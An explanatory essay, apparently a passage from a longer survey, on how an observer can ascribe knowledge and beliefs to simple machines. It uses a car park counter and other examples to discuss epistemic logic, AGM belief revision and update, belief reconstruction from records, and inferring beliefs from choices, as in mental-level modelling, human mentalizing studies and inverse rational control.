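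The argument depends on three assumptions: the robots make their first observations independently, the fact in question does not affect what they can do afterwards, and neither robot forgets anything. Without these, Alice's state of knowledge may be possible. Suppose the fact is that the line between the robots is working. Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so he knows that the line works. Alice doesn't know whether the message arrived, but she knows that if the line is broken, Bob can't tell whether it is broken or she sent nothing.

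Fagin and colleagues proved that systems meeting all three assumptions need an extra axiom: if the robots' combined information rules out some complete description of their environment, at least one robot must be able to rule it out alone. Dropping any one of the assumptions makes S5 sufficient again. This matters for ordinary programs because a machine that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory. An observer who assumes a forgetful program has perfect memory may wrongly conclude that some state of knowledge is impossible.

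### Knowing every theorem

In state 3 the car park counter knows that the number of cars is prime. It also knows every theorem of arithmetic, including those nobody has proved, because they are true in every situation. Logicians call this logical omniscience. It is a serious problem for a theory of human knowledge, since people don't know all the consequences of what they know.

Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, argued that logical omniscience is not a problem for machines that respond to their surroundings without reasoning. The observer uses the logic to describe the machine, which produces its next output without proving anything, so a proof that is too long is a problem only for the observer. This is a good answer for the counter, because calling it omniscient leads to no false predictions about its behavior.

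This definition works less well when a program has to calculate something from its information. Suppose a program stores a large number that is the product of two primes, and a lock opens only if the program sends it the smaller prime. The smaller prime is the same in every situation where the program stores that number, so by this definition the program knows which prime to send, even if it has no way of calculating it. An observer who relied on the definition would wrongly expect the lock to open. McCarthy's requirement that a machine believe only the obvious consequences of its beliefs would avoid this mistake.

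Logicians have tried to weaken omniscience by limiting what an agent is aware of or how many reasoning steps it can take. In one proposal Seel describes, each situation comes with a list of the sentences the agent is aware of, and the agent explicitly believes only sentences on that list. The logician Kurt Konolige found it clumsy to combine possible situations with lists. For a program that stores no sentences, the observer would also have to make up the list.

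### Which situations are possible

The counter knows that there are three cars only if its sensors never miss one. If they could miss any number of cars, every state would be compatible with any total from zero to six, and the counter would know nothing about how many cars there were. Most people would rather say that it is usually right but sometimes wrongly thinks there are three. Saying this requires an account of belief that allows for error.

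Rosenschein and Kaelbling report an attempt by Rosenschein and Michal Irani to replace certainty with probability. This change makes it harder to build a machine from separate parts. If one part knows p and another knows q, the two together know both. But something very probable given the state of one part may be very improbable given the states of the others. Rosenschein and Irani therefore had the designer state limits on some probabilities that hold even when only part of the machine's state is known.

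Even with perfect sensors, what the counter knows depends on which situations the observer counts as possible. If the owner paints a seventh space, state 3 becomes compatible with three cars or seven, so a counter in that state no longer knows that there are three, although nothing inside it has changed. If the observer considers only quiet days with never more than three cars, the counter always knows the exact number.

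The possible situations also depend on what the machine itself does. Rosenschein and Kaelbling noted that a designer can infer more from a state when the rest of the system, including the part that chooses actions, is more constrained. This dependence can make a specification impossible to satisfy. Suppose the counter controls the entrance barrier and must open it for an arriving car exactly when it knows that there is a free space. If the barrier opens in state 2, the car park can fill up, so state 2 is compatible with six cars and the barrier should have stayed shut. If the barrier stays shut in state 2, there are never more than two cars, so the counter knows that there are free spaces and should have opened it. This counter therefore cannot follow its instructions, but a counter with a third bit could, because it would know the exact number of cars.

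## Beliefs that can be wrong, and how they are corrected

If the car park counter's sensors can miss cars, the counter no longer knows how many there are, but it can still have beliefs about the number, some of them false.

### Ranking histories by plausibility

Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* keeps the earlier definition of knowledge and adds a ranking of histories by plausibility. A history is a complete account of what happens to a machine and its surroundings over time. The machine believes p if, among the histories compatible with its present state, those in which p is now true are more plausible than those in which p is now false. With finitely many possibilities, this means p is true in all the most plausible ones.

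For the car park, suppose a history is less plausible the more cars the sensors have missed so far. The numbers of cars compatible with each state then fall into three ranks.

| State | No car missed | One car missed | Two cars missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 4 | 1, 3 or 5 | 2 or 6 |
| 1 | 1 or 5 | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 or 6 | 1, 3 or 5 | 0 or 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 1 or 5 |

The first column of numbers gives the machine's beliefs, which are the same as what it knew when its sensors were perfect. In state 3 it believes there are three cars. If a fourth has entered undetected, that belief is false.

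Most of the logic of knowledge also applies to belief. The machine believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and it knows what it believes, because its beliefs depend only on its state. Knowledge must be true, but beliefs can be false, so the logic of belief replaces that requirement with a weaker one, that the machine never believes a contradiction.

Ascribing every belief whose probability is above one half can leave a machine believing two things but not their conjunction. If the entrance and exit sensors are each working, independently, with probability 0.6, the machine would believe that each sensor was working but not that both were, since the probability of that is only 0.36. Friedman and Halpern therefore required rankings in which two beliefs always combine into one, and counting missed cars gives such a ranking.

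Their main example is a circuit that adds three binary digits using five gates. A tester sets the inputs to 1, 0 and 1, and both output digits come out wrong. A fault in one particular gate would explain this, and so would either of two pairs of faults. If the tester always ranks fewer faults as more plausible, she believes that the single gate is faulty. If she ranks one set of faults as more plausible than another only when the second contains all of the first and more, she can't compare the three explanations, and believes only that one of them is right. The observations are the same in both cases, so the difference in belief comes from the ranking.

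Friedman and Halpern compared choosing a ranking to choosing a Bayesian's prior probabilities, and thought that many applications have a natural choice. A person might hold such a ranking, but nothing in the counter corresponds to one, so the observer has to supply it from what she knows about the sensors. An observer who thought the sensors usually missed one car a day would supply a different ranking and so ascribe different beliefs to the counter.

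They proved that if a machine has a clock and forgets nothing, its beliefs change by a simple rule. At each step the machine discards the histories that the new observation excludes and leaves the rest in the same order. They called this conditioning, after the similar operation on probabilities. It works better after a surprise than the probabilistic version, because one cannot condition a probability on an event of probability zero, whereas a ranking usually has a next-best history left. The counter has no clock and forgets a great deal, so the rule does not apply to it, and an observer has to work out its beliefs from each state separately.

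### Revision: the old belief was a mistake

The standard theory of how to absorb a surprise dates from 1985. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed it, and it goes by their initials, AGM. According to Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, it grew out of the philosophy of science, where one can assume that the laws of physics stay the same while a scientist tests them. The theory starts with a set of beliefs and a new sentence, and its postulates limit what the new set can be:

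- The new beliefs include the new sentence.
- If the sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all, adds the sentence and draws the consequences.
- The new beliefs are consistent unless the sentence contradicts itself.
- Two logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.
- If q is consistent with what the agent believes after learning p, then learning "p and q" has the same result as learning p and simply adding q.

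These postulates do not determine which old beliefs the agent should give up when the new sentence contradicts them. Later theorems showed that any method satisfying the postulates works as if the agent ranked all possible situations, with those that fit its present beliefs at the top. When the agent learns p, it comes to believe whatever is true in all of the highest-ranked situations in which p is true.

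The table of missed cars provides such a ranking. An agent that starts with the beliefs and ranking of state 3 and learns that there are fewer than 5 cars still believes there are 3. If it learns that the number is even, it drops to the next rank and believes there are 0, 2, 4 or 6. If it learns that the number is odd but not 3, it drops one rank further and believes there are 1 or 5.

### Update: the world has changed

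When a car leaves, the belief that there are three cars can become false without having been a mistake. In 1991 Katsuno and Mendelzon called this kind of change "update" and gave it its own postulates. Friedman and Halpern trace the idea to databases. If someone enters "Table 7 is in Office 2" in a database that has the table in Office 1, the natural conclusion is that somebody moved the table, not that the earlier entry was wrong.

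One postulate is the same as in AGM: the agent believes what it has just learned. Another separates the two theories. In an update, the agent takes each situation it considers possible, works out the smallest change that would make the new sentence true, and pools the results. If A is the set of situations the agent considers possible, then:

revision by p = the highest-ranked situations in which p is true

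update by p = for every w in A, the situations closest to w in which p is true

Suppose an agent believes, as in state 2, that there are two cars or six, and then learns that there are at most three. If an attendant has counted the cars, the agent should rule out six and believe there are two, which is revision. If instead the owner has just had cars towed away, if necessary, until no more than three were left, the agent should believe there are two or three, because two cars would still be two and the smallest change to six would leave three. The agent starts with the same beliefs and learns the same sentence in both cases, but what it should conclude depends on whether the world has changed.

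The counter reasonably treats every passing car as a change in the world, but it does not always obey the postulate about pooling. With perfect sensors, a departure in state 0 takes the counter to state 3, which drops the possibility that the car park was empty instead of updating it. Friedman and Halpern make the same point about an agent who thinks Mr Bond may be dead and then sees him alive. Since the dead do not revive, she should drop the possibility that he was dead instead of looking for the smallest change that would bring him back.

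More seriously, update can't correct beliefs about the past. In another of their examples, a woman parks her car with a full tank, spends some time indoors and comes out to find the car where she left it. She then notices that the tank is no longer full. She might well conclude that her husband had borrowed the car. But their model of update prefers histories where anything odd happens as late as possible. Because she still believed when she came out that the car had not moved and the tank was full, the model implies that the fuel must have vanished after that.

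*Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) describes someone who dips what she believes is litmus paper into a beaker of unknown contents. If the paper does not react as litmus would, she should conclude that it was never litmus paper, and have no opinion about the beaker's contents. The article proposes that she revise her initial beliefs, then work out what dipping the paper would have done. In *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2006) ranked both the actions and the states of the world at each moment, so that their method also covers failed actions and mistaken perceptions.

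Friedman and Halpern thought that much of the difference between revision and update comes from the language used to express the beliefs. Adding a time to "there are three cars", as in "there were three cars at nine o'clock", gives a sentence that later events can't make false. If the observer adds a time to every sentence, an update becomes very nearly a revision of beliefs about the whole history, and both work by conditioning. This is helpful in theory, but it requires a machine whose state can distinguish what happened at nine from what happened at ten.

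### A reset that the state cannot record

Suppose the attendant walks round every evening and, if he sees no cars, presses an "empty" button that sets the counter to 0. One evening he presses it when the counter is in state 3. No car has left at that moment, so the belief that there were three cars was already false, and the reset counts as revision.

A machine with a complete log could carry out this revision. If the log showed three arrivals and no departures when the attendant signalled that the car park was empty, the machine would fall back on histories in which the sensors missed three departures. It would then believe both that the car park was empty and that its sensors had been failing. The two-bit counter just goes to state 0, which it also reaches when a fourth car arrives. If the sensors have missed no cars, state 0 fits either no cars or four. Immediately after the signal, the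 counter therefore believes only that there are no cars or four cars. This breaks the first AGM postulate, because the counter does not believe what it has just been told.

No single belief suits state 0, because the machine enters it both on a reset and when it detects a fourth car. If an observer ascribed the belief "The car park is empty" to that state, the reset would satisfy the postulate, but detecting a fourth car would take the machine from believing there were three cars to believing there were none. With a third bit, the program could count to six and use different states for the two events, although it still would not remember that its sensors had missed anything.

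Friedman and Halpern's theorems do not cover such a program, because they assume that the agent's state contains every observation it has ever made. They also assume that observations are always true, so an agent that learned p and later "not p" about an unchanging world would permanently hold contradictory beliefs. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern argued that any theory of belief change should specify whether the agent knows its observations are true or only believes them, and if it only believes them, how firmly.

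Even a machine with plenty of memory may have good reason not to believe what it is told. In *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern noted that people rarely criticize the first postulate, but they considered it often undesirable when observations are noisy. If the attendant sometimes presses the button by accident, one accident may be more plausible than three missed departures, in which case a program with a complete log should ignore him. That program would have a reason to reject the message, whereas the two-bit counter has no way to store it.

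### Two states with the same beliefs

In the AGM theory, an agent's new beliefs depend only on its old beliefs and the new sentence. Friedman and Halpern gave an example in which they also depend on parts of the state s other than Bel(s). An agent believes p and q, and is more confident of q. If it learns that they are not both true, it gives up p. But if it first observes p, which strengthens its belief in p, and then learns that p and q are not both true, it gives up q. Observing p did not change which sentences the agent believed, so by the AGM postulates it should have ended up with the same beliefs either way.

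If a scheduler counted how many messages supported each entry in its records, it could have the same beliefs in two states but respond differently to the next message. The observer's list of beliefs would be correct for both states but would not be enough to predict what the program would believe next.

Darwiche and Pearl responded by applying revision to a richer belief state, which includes how plausible the agent finds things it does not believe. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) explains that a set of beliefs alone can't represent these comparisons. *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction* (2019) lists the four postulates they added for an agent that learns μ and then α:

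1. If α implies μ, the result is the same as learning α alone.
2. If α contradicts μ, the result is also the same as learning α alone.
3. If the agent would believe μ after learning α alone, it still does when it has learned μ first.
4. If the agent would not reject μ after learning α alone, it still does not when it has learned μ first.

The two-bit counter can satisfy these rules for a bad reason. Suppose the attendant also has a button marked "full", which sets the counter to state 2. If he presses "full" and then "empty", the counter ends in state 0, just as if he had pressed only "empty". The second rule holds because the counter keeps no record of the first message. The counter does not believe even the last message, but an observer who tested it only against these four rules would think it handled sequences of messages well.

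These theories generally require far more memory than a small program has. There are 47,293 ways to rank the seven possible numbers of cars, allowing ties, so a program that could hold any of these rankings would need 16 bits for the ranking alone. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) gives postulates that single out one method of revision, but its algorithm takes time exponential in the number of possible situations, and twenty yes-or-no facts already make about a million situations. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) studies agents that accept a new belief only if it is rooted in a restricted set of basic ones, which limits what they accept rather than what they can remember.

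### Reconstructing beliefs from a record

Booth and Nittka's *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* considers an observer who, unlike the observer so far, can't see the agent's internal states. She has only a record of the messages the agent received and, after each one, one thing it believed and perhaps some things it did not believe. She wants to know what the agent believed at the start, what else it believed along the way, and what it will believe after the next message.

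Booth and Nittka assumed that the agent's state consists of a core belief, which no message can dislodge, and a list of sentences, to which the agent adds each new message. To work out what the agent believes, one starts with the core belief and goes back through the list from the newest sentence to the oldest, adding only sentences that are consistent with those already collected. The observer then has to find a core belief and an initial list that would produce the record.

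Usually many combinations of beliefs can account for the record. The method returns the one that assumes as little as possible, called the rational explanation. It has the weakest core belief that can account for the record. Given that core, it ascribes the fewest beliefs before the first message, then the fewest after the first message, and so on. The algorithm starts without a core belief, and adds or strengthens one only when the record can't be explained otherwise.

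Suppose someone tells a program that the power failed last night, and it then believes that the backup did not run. The method infers that the program already believed "If the power failed, the backup did not run", and ascribes nothing else. It also predicts that if the program is now told that the power did not fail, it will believe this and have no opinion about whether the backup ran, because the power failure was its only reason for thinking that the backup had not run.

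The method can also recover beliefs that nobody recorded. Put into everyday terms, one of Booth and Nittka's examples might concern a program that monitors a production line:

| Message | Recorded | Beliefs in the rational explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The power is on | It believes the line is running | Power on, line running, no fault |
| There is a fault | It no longer believes the line is running | Power on, fault, technician present |
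| The technician has gone home | It believes there is no fault | Power on, no fault, technician gone, line running |

The core belief is that a fault and an absent technician never occur together. Without it, the program would have continued to believe there was a fault after the third message. The observer can also infer that the program believed there was no fault before it was told of one. If it had held no opinion, it could have accepted the fault and still believed that the line was running. By the end it again believes that the line is running, though this does not appear in the record.

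These conclusions depend on the record being complete. Suppose a program is told that the printer is free and believes it, then is told that job 7 has arrived and believes that the printer is not free. The method ascribes a permanent core belief that if job 7 has arrived, the printer is not free. But the observer may have missed a message in between that the printer was busy. If that message is added to the record, the method ascribes no core belief. Extra entries at the beginning or end of a record can only strengthen the core belief, but one in the middle can remove it. Booth and Nittka acknowledged that assuming no missed messages is "rather strong". They also assumed that the reports of what the agent believed are correct and that the observer knows how the agent revises its beliefs. Even with these assumptions, the algorithm may have to try an exponential number of core beliefs.

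The assumed method of revision causes trouble when the world changes. For example, a car park counter with a third bit learns that the car park is empty, then that a car has arrived, then that the car has left. It believes in turn that the car park is empty, not empty, and empty again. To explain the second belief, the core belief must imply that if a car has arrived, the car park is not empty. But the program ends up believing that the car park is empty, so the observer has to conclude that it now believes no car ever arrived, whereas a sensible person would believe that a car came and went.

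The method fails completely for the two-bit counter. After the attendant's signal, the counter believes neither that the car park is empty nor that it is not. Booth and Nittka's simplest example of a record with no explanation is of this kind, because in their model an agent that has heard a sentence always believes either that sentence or its negation from then on. Their agent never deletes a message from its list, whereas the counter keeps only two bits.

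Booth and Nittka were thinking of conversations between people and machines, where a question such as "Is the printer free?" shows that the speaker does not know. A scheduler or a thermostat does not ask questions or report beliefs, so an observer who can't see its states can infer its beliefs only from its actions.

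## Working out beliefs from what a program chooses

An action is evidence of a belief only if the observer assumes something about what the agent wants. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994), in *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, worked out a formal method for inferring a machine's beliefs from its actions. They wanted to know where a machine's beliefs come from and when an observer can ascribe beliefs to it.

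They built on McCarthy's work and on a proposal by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. Newell held that computers have a "knowledge level" above the level of their programs. At this level, an observer describes a machine only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows, and predicts that it will choose any action it knows will lead to one of its goals. The machine's knowledge is whatever the observer can ascribe to it so that its behaviour follows from this rule. Newell accepted that the rule often doesn't determine what an agent will do. In a short story he used as an example, a princess has to signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful rival whom he would then marry. The princess knows which is which, but we could not work out which door she chose even from a complete account of what she knows.

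### Beliefs that would make the action the best one

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, a machine has beliefs, preferences and a rule for deciding under uncertainty. In each state, it treats a set of worlds as plausible and believes whatever is true in all of them. The observer picks this set from the worlds in which the machine could be in that state, the same worlds that Rosenschein used to define knowledge. The machine's preferences give a number, or utility, to each course of events. Its decision rule compares plans only by their utilities in the plausible worlds. The "agency hypothesis" is that the machine always follows a plan that is best by this rule.

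To ascribe beliefs, the observer takes the utilities and the decision rule as given, then looks for plausible worlds that would have made the observed actions best. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997) treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which each action rules out some candidates.

In *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a robot that has to find a can at position A, B or C. It can recognize the can from two metres away, and it scores 30 points for finding it, minus one for each metre travelled. Going to A, about 11 metres away, and then if necessary to B, four metres further on, will score 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. An observer sees the robot set off up the left-hand side, towards A and B. If it had thought only one position plausible, it would have headed straight there. If it had thought the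 can was at B or C, it would have kept closer to them, and if it had thought all three positions plausible, a path up the middle would have been better. The observer concludes that the robot believes the can is at A or B.

Brafman and Tennenholtz defended the assumption of rationality by arguing that people design machines for a purpose, so a machine acts as an agent of its designer. This is a good reason to use the method on a scheduler that works, but a weaker one when the scheduler has a bug, which is often when people most want to know what it believes.

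### An umbrella and the worst-case rule

Brafman and Tennenholtz studied maximin, a decision rule that chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. Suppose a program has to decide whether its owner should take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 5 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry.

| Ascribed belief | Worst outcome of taking it | Worst outcome of leaving it | Choice |
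|---|---|---|---|
| "It will rain" | 5 | 0 | take |
| "It will be dry" | 3 | 8 | leave |
| Unsure | 3 | 0 | take |

If the program takes the umbrella, it must either believe that it will rain or be unsure. If it leaves the umbrella, it must believe that it will not rain.

Another choice could show whether a program that takes the umbrella is sure of rain. Suppose it can instead choose a heavy raincoat, worth 6 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. A program that believes it will rain will prefer the raincoat, because 6 is more than 5. An unsure program will still choose the umbrella, because the umbrella's worst outcome is 3 and the raincoat's is 1.

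The 1997 article also suggested two criteria for choosing between models that all fit the behaviour, and gave conditions under which the criteria select just one model. In their work on prediction, Brafman and Tennenholtz looked for the "most general" beliefs, which make the fewest assumptions because they treat as plausible as many worlds as the behaviour allows. For a program that has only taken the umbrella, this means ascribing uncertainty. This cautious preference differs from McCarthy's rule of economy, which favours fewer beliefs but provides no way to compare a definite belief with a vague one.

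The conclusion also depends on the decision rule. A program that looked only at the best outcome of each action would leave the umbrella when unsure, because 8 is more than 5, so taking it would show that the program believed it would rain. A program that compared average outcomes would be indifferent when unsure, because both averages are 4. A program that maximized expected utility and gave rain probability p would value taking the umbrella at 3 + 2p and leaving it at 8 − 8p, so it would take the umbrella whenever p was above 0.5.

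### When some belief fits

Sometimes no belief can explain a program's choice. Suppose the program chooses a broken umbrella worth 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. The good umbrella is worth more in both cases, so no belief about the weather could make the broken one the best choice. The observer has to change her assumptions about what the program wants or how it decides, or stop describing it in terms of beliefs and wants.

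Brafman and Tennenholtz first characterized a class of "goal-seeking" agents that an observer can describe in this way. Lang (2004) explains in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions* that these agents have binary preferences, so an outcome either achieves the goal or does not. If such a scheduler sends a backup to disk 2 because it expects the backup to succeed, the observer can infer that the scheduler believes disk 2 has room. But if the scheduler knows of no plan that would work in every plausible world, every plan has the same worst outcome, and the observer can infer nothing about its beliefs from its choice.

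*On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (1997) extended the result to utilities with more than two values. The paper starts from the machine's policy. A policy normally specifies what a system would do after any sequence of inputs. Here it also ranks all the actions available in each state of information, so it shows what the machine would do if its top-ranked action were unavailable.

Suppose the program leaves the umbrella when it has no information about the weather. If it took both kinds of weather seriously, the worst-case rule would make it take the umbrella, so it must be ignoring the possibility of rain. The observer records that it treats dry weather as more plausible than rain. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, if all the utilities are different, there is a plausibility ordering that explains the whole policy exactly when two conditions hold:

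1. These comparisons never form a circle, such as rain being more plausible than snow, snow more plausible than dry weather, and dry weather more plausible than rain.
2. Suppose the machine prefers action a to action a′ in some state of information. Take the most plausible worlds in that state, and let w be the one where a′ turns out worst. The machine must still prefer a when its information leaves only w and any one other of these worlds.

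Checking these conditions would take far more evidence than an observer could collect by watching the machine. The theorem assumes a state of information for every set of possible worlds, so with only 20 worlds the observer would have to find out about a million rankings. An observer will usually have to assume that the conditions hold, or learn enough about the program's code to show that they do.

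### Predicting the next action

Once the observer has ascribed beliefs that fit the machine's past actions, she can use them to predict its next action. She updates them with what the machine has observed since, then works out which action would now be best. The robot that believes the can is at A or B should keep going until it is close enough to see which. If it then sees the can at B, it no longer has reason to believe the can is at A, and it should turn right towards B.

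The middle step needs a rule for how the machine's beliefs change, because otherwise the observer could not use its old beliefs to predict its new ones. Brafman and Tennenholtz called beliefs "admissible" if they change as follows. As long as the new information fits at least one course of events that the machine considered plausible, the machine keeps all those that fit and drops the rest. If none fits, the machine is in a "revision state" and can adopt any beliefs that its information allows. The first part resembles the AGM rule for information consistent with existing beliefs. The second gives the observer little basis for predicting the new beliefs. If the robot learns that the can is at neither A nor B, it must conclude that the can is at C. But if there were also a position D, the rule would not determine whether the robot now believed C, believed D or was unsure, and the observer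 would have to watch its next move to find out.

Brafman and Tennenholtz did not assume that machines actually change their beliefs this way. A machine might have no explicit beliefs and might update its state by "some complex assembler routine". They proved that if an observer can ascribe beliefs to a machine at the start and in each later revision state, she can ascribe admissible beliefs to it in every state. These are the beliefs the machine would have if it kept one fixed ranking of the possible starting worlds and always believed the most plausible ones that its information had not ruled out. A machine with such beliefs would still favour the plan it chose at the start in every later state.

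These results require a machine that never forgets and has finitely many states. They also require a decision rule that satisfies the sure-thing principle, which says that if the machine prefers an action given each of two sets of plausible worlds, it must also prefer that action given the two sets combined. The worst-case rule satisfies this principle. The car park counter forgets, so the theorem does not guarantee that an observer can ascribe admissible beliefs to it.

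They also described an algorithm for finding the most general admissible beliefs. Its running time grows in proportion to i²mc, where i is the number of possible starting worlds, m is the number of states the machine might reach, and c is the time it takes to find suitable beliefs for one state. The algorithm is practical for a small robot, but i can be enormous for a program that deals with many independent facts.

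### The same choices from different beliefs and goals

So far the observer has known the utilities. Suppose a program takes the umbrella when it knows it will rain, and leaves it when it knows it will be dry or has no information. With the original utilities, it must treat dry weather as more plausible. But if being caught in the rain without an umbrella is worth 4 instead of 0, the program will still take the umbrella when it knows it will rain, because having it in the rain is worth 5. With no information, it will leave the umbrella, because the worst outcome of leaving it is worth 4 and the worst outcome of taking it is worth 3. These new utilities explain all three choices without any belief that dry weather is more plausible.

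Brafman and Tennenholtz reported that this holds generally. If the observer is free to choose the utilities, a plausibility ranking doesn't let her explain any choices that she couldn't explain without one. She can't identify the decision rule either. Any policy that fits the worst-case rule also fits, with different utilities, a rule that minimizes the greatest possible regret. Regret is the gap between an action's outcome and the best outcome available in the same world. With enough freedom, she can find a goal to fit any deterministic policy.

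Lang gives an example involving a sequence of actions, which we can picture as a program controlling two lamps. The program checks whether lamp Y is on, finds that it is, and then flips the switch for lamp X. If it initially believed that the lamps were in the same state, it now believes that X was on, so it must have wanted X off. If it initially believed that they were in opposite states, it must have wanted X on. Lang assumed that an agent's beliefs may be incomplete but are never false, so an observer who could see lamp X could rule out one of these explanations, but she could not do so if she allowed for false beliefs.

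Probabilities have the same problem. Suppose a solar-powered weather station accepts or refuses bets on rain, paid in units of battery charge. One observer says that it gives rain probability 0.5 and values a unit of charge equally in any weather. Another says that it gives rain probability only 0.25, but values charge three times as much when it rains, because its panels then produce very little. For a bet that wins w units if it rains and loses l units otherwise, the two expected values are:

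0.5w − 0.5l = 0.5(w − l)

0.25 × 3w − 0.75l = 0.75(w − l)

Both are positive exactly when w is greater than l, so the station would accept the same bets on either account. Its choices depend only on the product of probability and value in each kind of weather, so an observer can always explain the same choices by lowering one and raising the other.

Watching the station learn does not help either. Suppose it receives a signal that is three times as likely when rain is coming. The usual rule for updating probabilities raises the first observer's figure from 0.5 to 0.75 and the second's from 0.25 to 0.5. The expected values are now 0.75w − 0.25l and 1.5w − 0.5l. The second is twice the first, so the observers still predict the same bets.

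The standard way to derive probabilities from choices comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. As Brafman and Tennenholtz explain, Savage gave conditions on an agent's choices under which an observer can describe it as maximizing expected utility. His theorem yields a single probability distribution only because he attached utilities to outcomes alone, so a unit of charge has to be worth the same in every kind of weather. Economists call utility state-dependent if it varies with the weather or any other state of the world. An observer using Savage's method would ascribe probability 0.5 to the weather station even if the second observer was right, because the station's choices would satisfy Savage's conditions either way. To decide between the two accounts, an observer needs evidence other than the station's choices, such as how quickly the battery runs down in the rain.

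### How people infer beliefs from movement

People infer beliefs from choices all the time. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested how they do it. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides another parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees a Lebanese truck, then goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought a Mexican truck would be parked behind the building, although none appears in the scene.

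The researchers modelled the student as an agent solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard description of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the whole state of the world, and keeps track of what it cannot see with probabilities. For a single action, their model combines four factors:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

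S is the situation, P is what the student sees, D is his desires, A is his action, and B is his beliefs before looking (B₀) and after (B₁). Read from right to left, the factors give the probability of his initial beliefs and desires in that situation, what he would see, how his beliefs would change, and what he would then do. The model assumes that he usually takes the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and that each step carries a small penalty.

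Sixteen participants watched animations in which a triangle represented the student. They rated how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had first believed about the hidden spot. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's predictions for 73 scenarios, leaving out five others in which his behaviour had no rational explanation. A second experiment used 19 scenarios in which the agent could see three food carts but participants could not. Participants had to work out where the carts were from how the agent moved. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

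| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Simple cues from movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second and third models show that people consider both what the agent can see and how far it has to walk. The last model only linked movement towards a place with wanting or expecting something there. It predicted ratings of belief as well as the full model did, though its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and it needed ten weights fitted to the data. The second experiment gives better evidence that people reason about the agent's beliefs, because this kind of model did much worse there, even with 48 fitted weights.

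These figures measure agreement with people, not whether the ascribed beliefs were correct, since the triangle had no beliefs. The student's walk is ambiguous in the same way as the weather station's bets. Someone who slightly prefers Mexican food and is confident of finding it might take the same route as someone who strongly prefers it but doubts he will find it. The model gives some probability to both explanations. It can narrow them down only because it assumes that the student's desires stay the same and that he values each truck's food the same wherever the trucks are.

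People can also infer mental states from the traces that actions leave behind. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger modelled such inferences in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, for example inferring from an open door that someone left in a hurry. An engineer might similarly have to work out from leftover temporary files what a program believed before it crashed.

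### Recovering mistaken assumptions

The student in Baker's model could be wrong about which truck was there, but not about how the world worked. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) treats animals as acting optimally given assumptions about how the world works, which may be false. It tries to infer both those assumptions and the beliefs they produce from moment to moment.

Suppose parcels arrive at a hatch every five minutes on average, but a robot checks only every twenty. It might believe that parcels are rare, or its rewards might include a large penalty for each trip. In inverse reinforcement learning, an established method, the observer assumes she knows the agent's model of the world and infers its rewards. If she supposed that the robot knew the true rate, she would infer that it was avoiding the penalty. In inverse optimal control, she takes the rewards as known and infers the agent's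 model of the world, so she would conclude that the robot was mistaken about the rate. In inverse rational control, she estimates both together, but she can tell the two explanations apart only if they would lead to different behaviour in some of the recorded circumstances.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes the procedure for tasks in which position and movement vary continuously. The observer records events in the world and the agent's actions, but cannot see the agent's beliefs and may not see its exact sensory readings. She trains a family of optimal agents that covers many possible assumptions and rewards, then finds the member that makes the recorded actions most probable. This also lets her estimate the agent's beliefs at each moment, as probabilities for the hidden state of the world given everything the agent had seen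 and done.

The 2020 version tested the method on a simulated agent whose assumptions the researchers knew, and recovered them. This shows that the search works when the agent is optimal under some assumptions in the family searched. A real program may not be optimal under any of them, and the method would still return whichever assumptions fitted best.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) added a framework for finding the inferred beliefs in neural activity. In a talk on this work, Xaq Pitkow described a test on an artificial neural network trained to forage. The researchers inferred from its behaviour what a rational agent in its place would believe, then looked for those beliefs in its activity and found the properties that implemented them. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to behaviour, because the activity could have failed to match the inferred beliefs.

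Applying such methods outside the laboratory is much harder. *Computational elements of natural vision* considers people choosing where to look as they walk over rough ground. To model these choices, researchers would need to know how uncertain the walkers are about the terrain and about where their feet will land, how much they would learn from each glance, and what they value and try to avoid. The article recommends starting with laboratory tasks that share the main features of natural ones but let researchers control these quantities.

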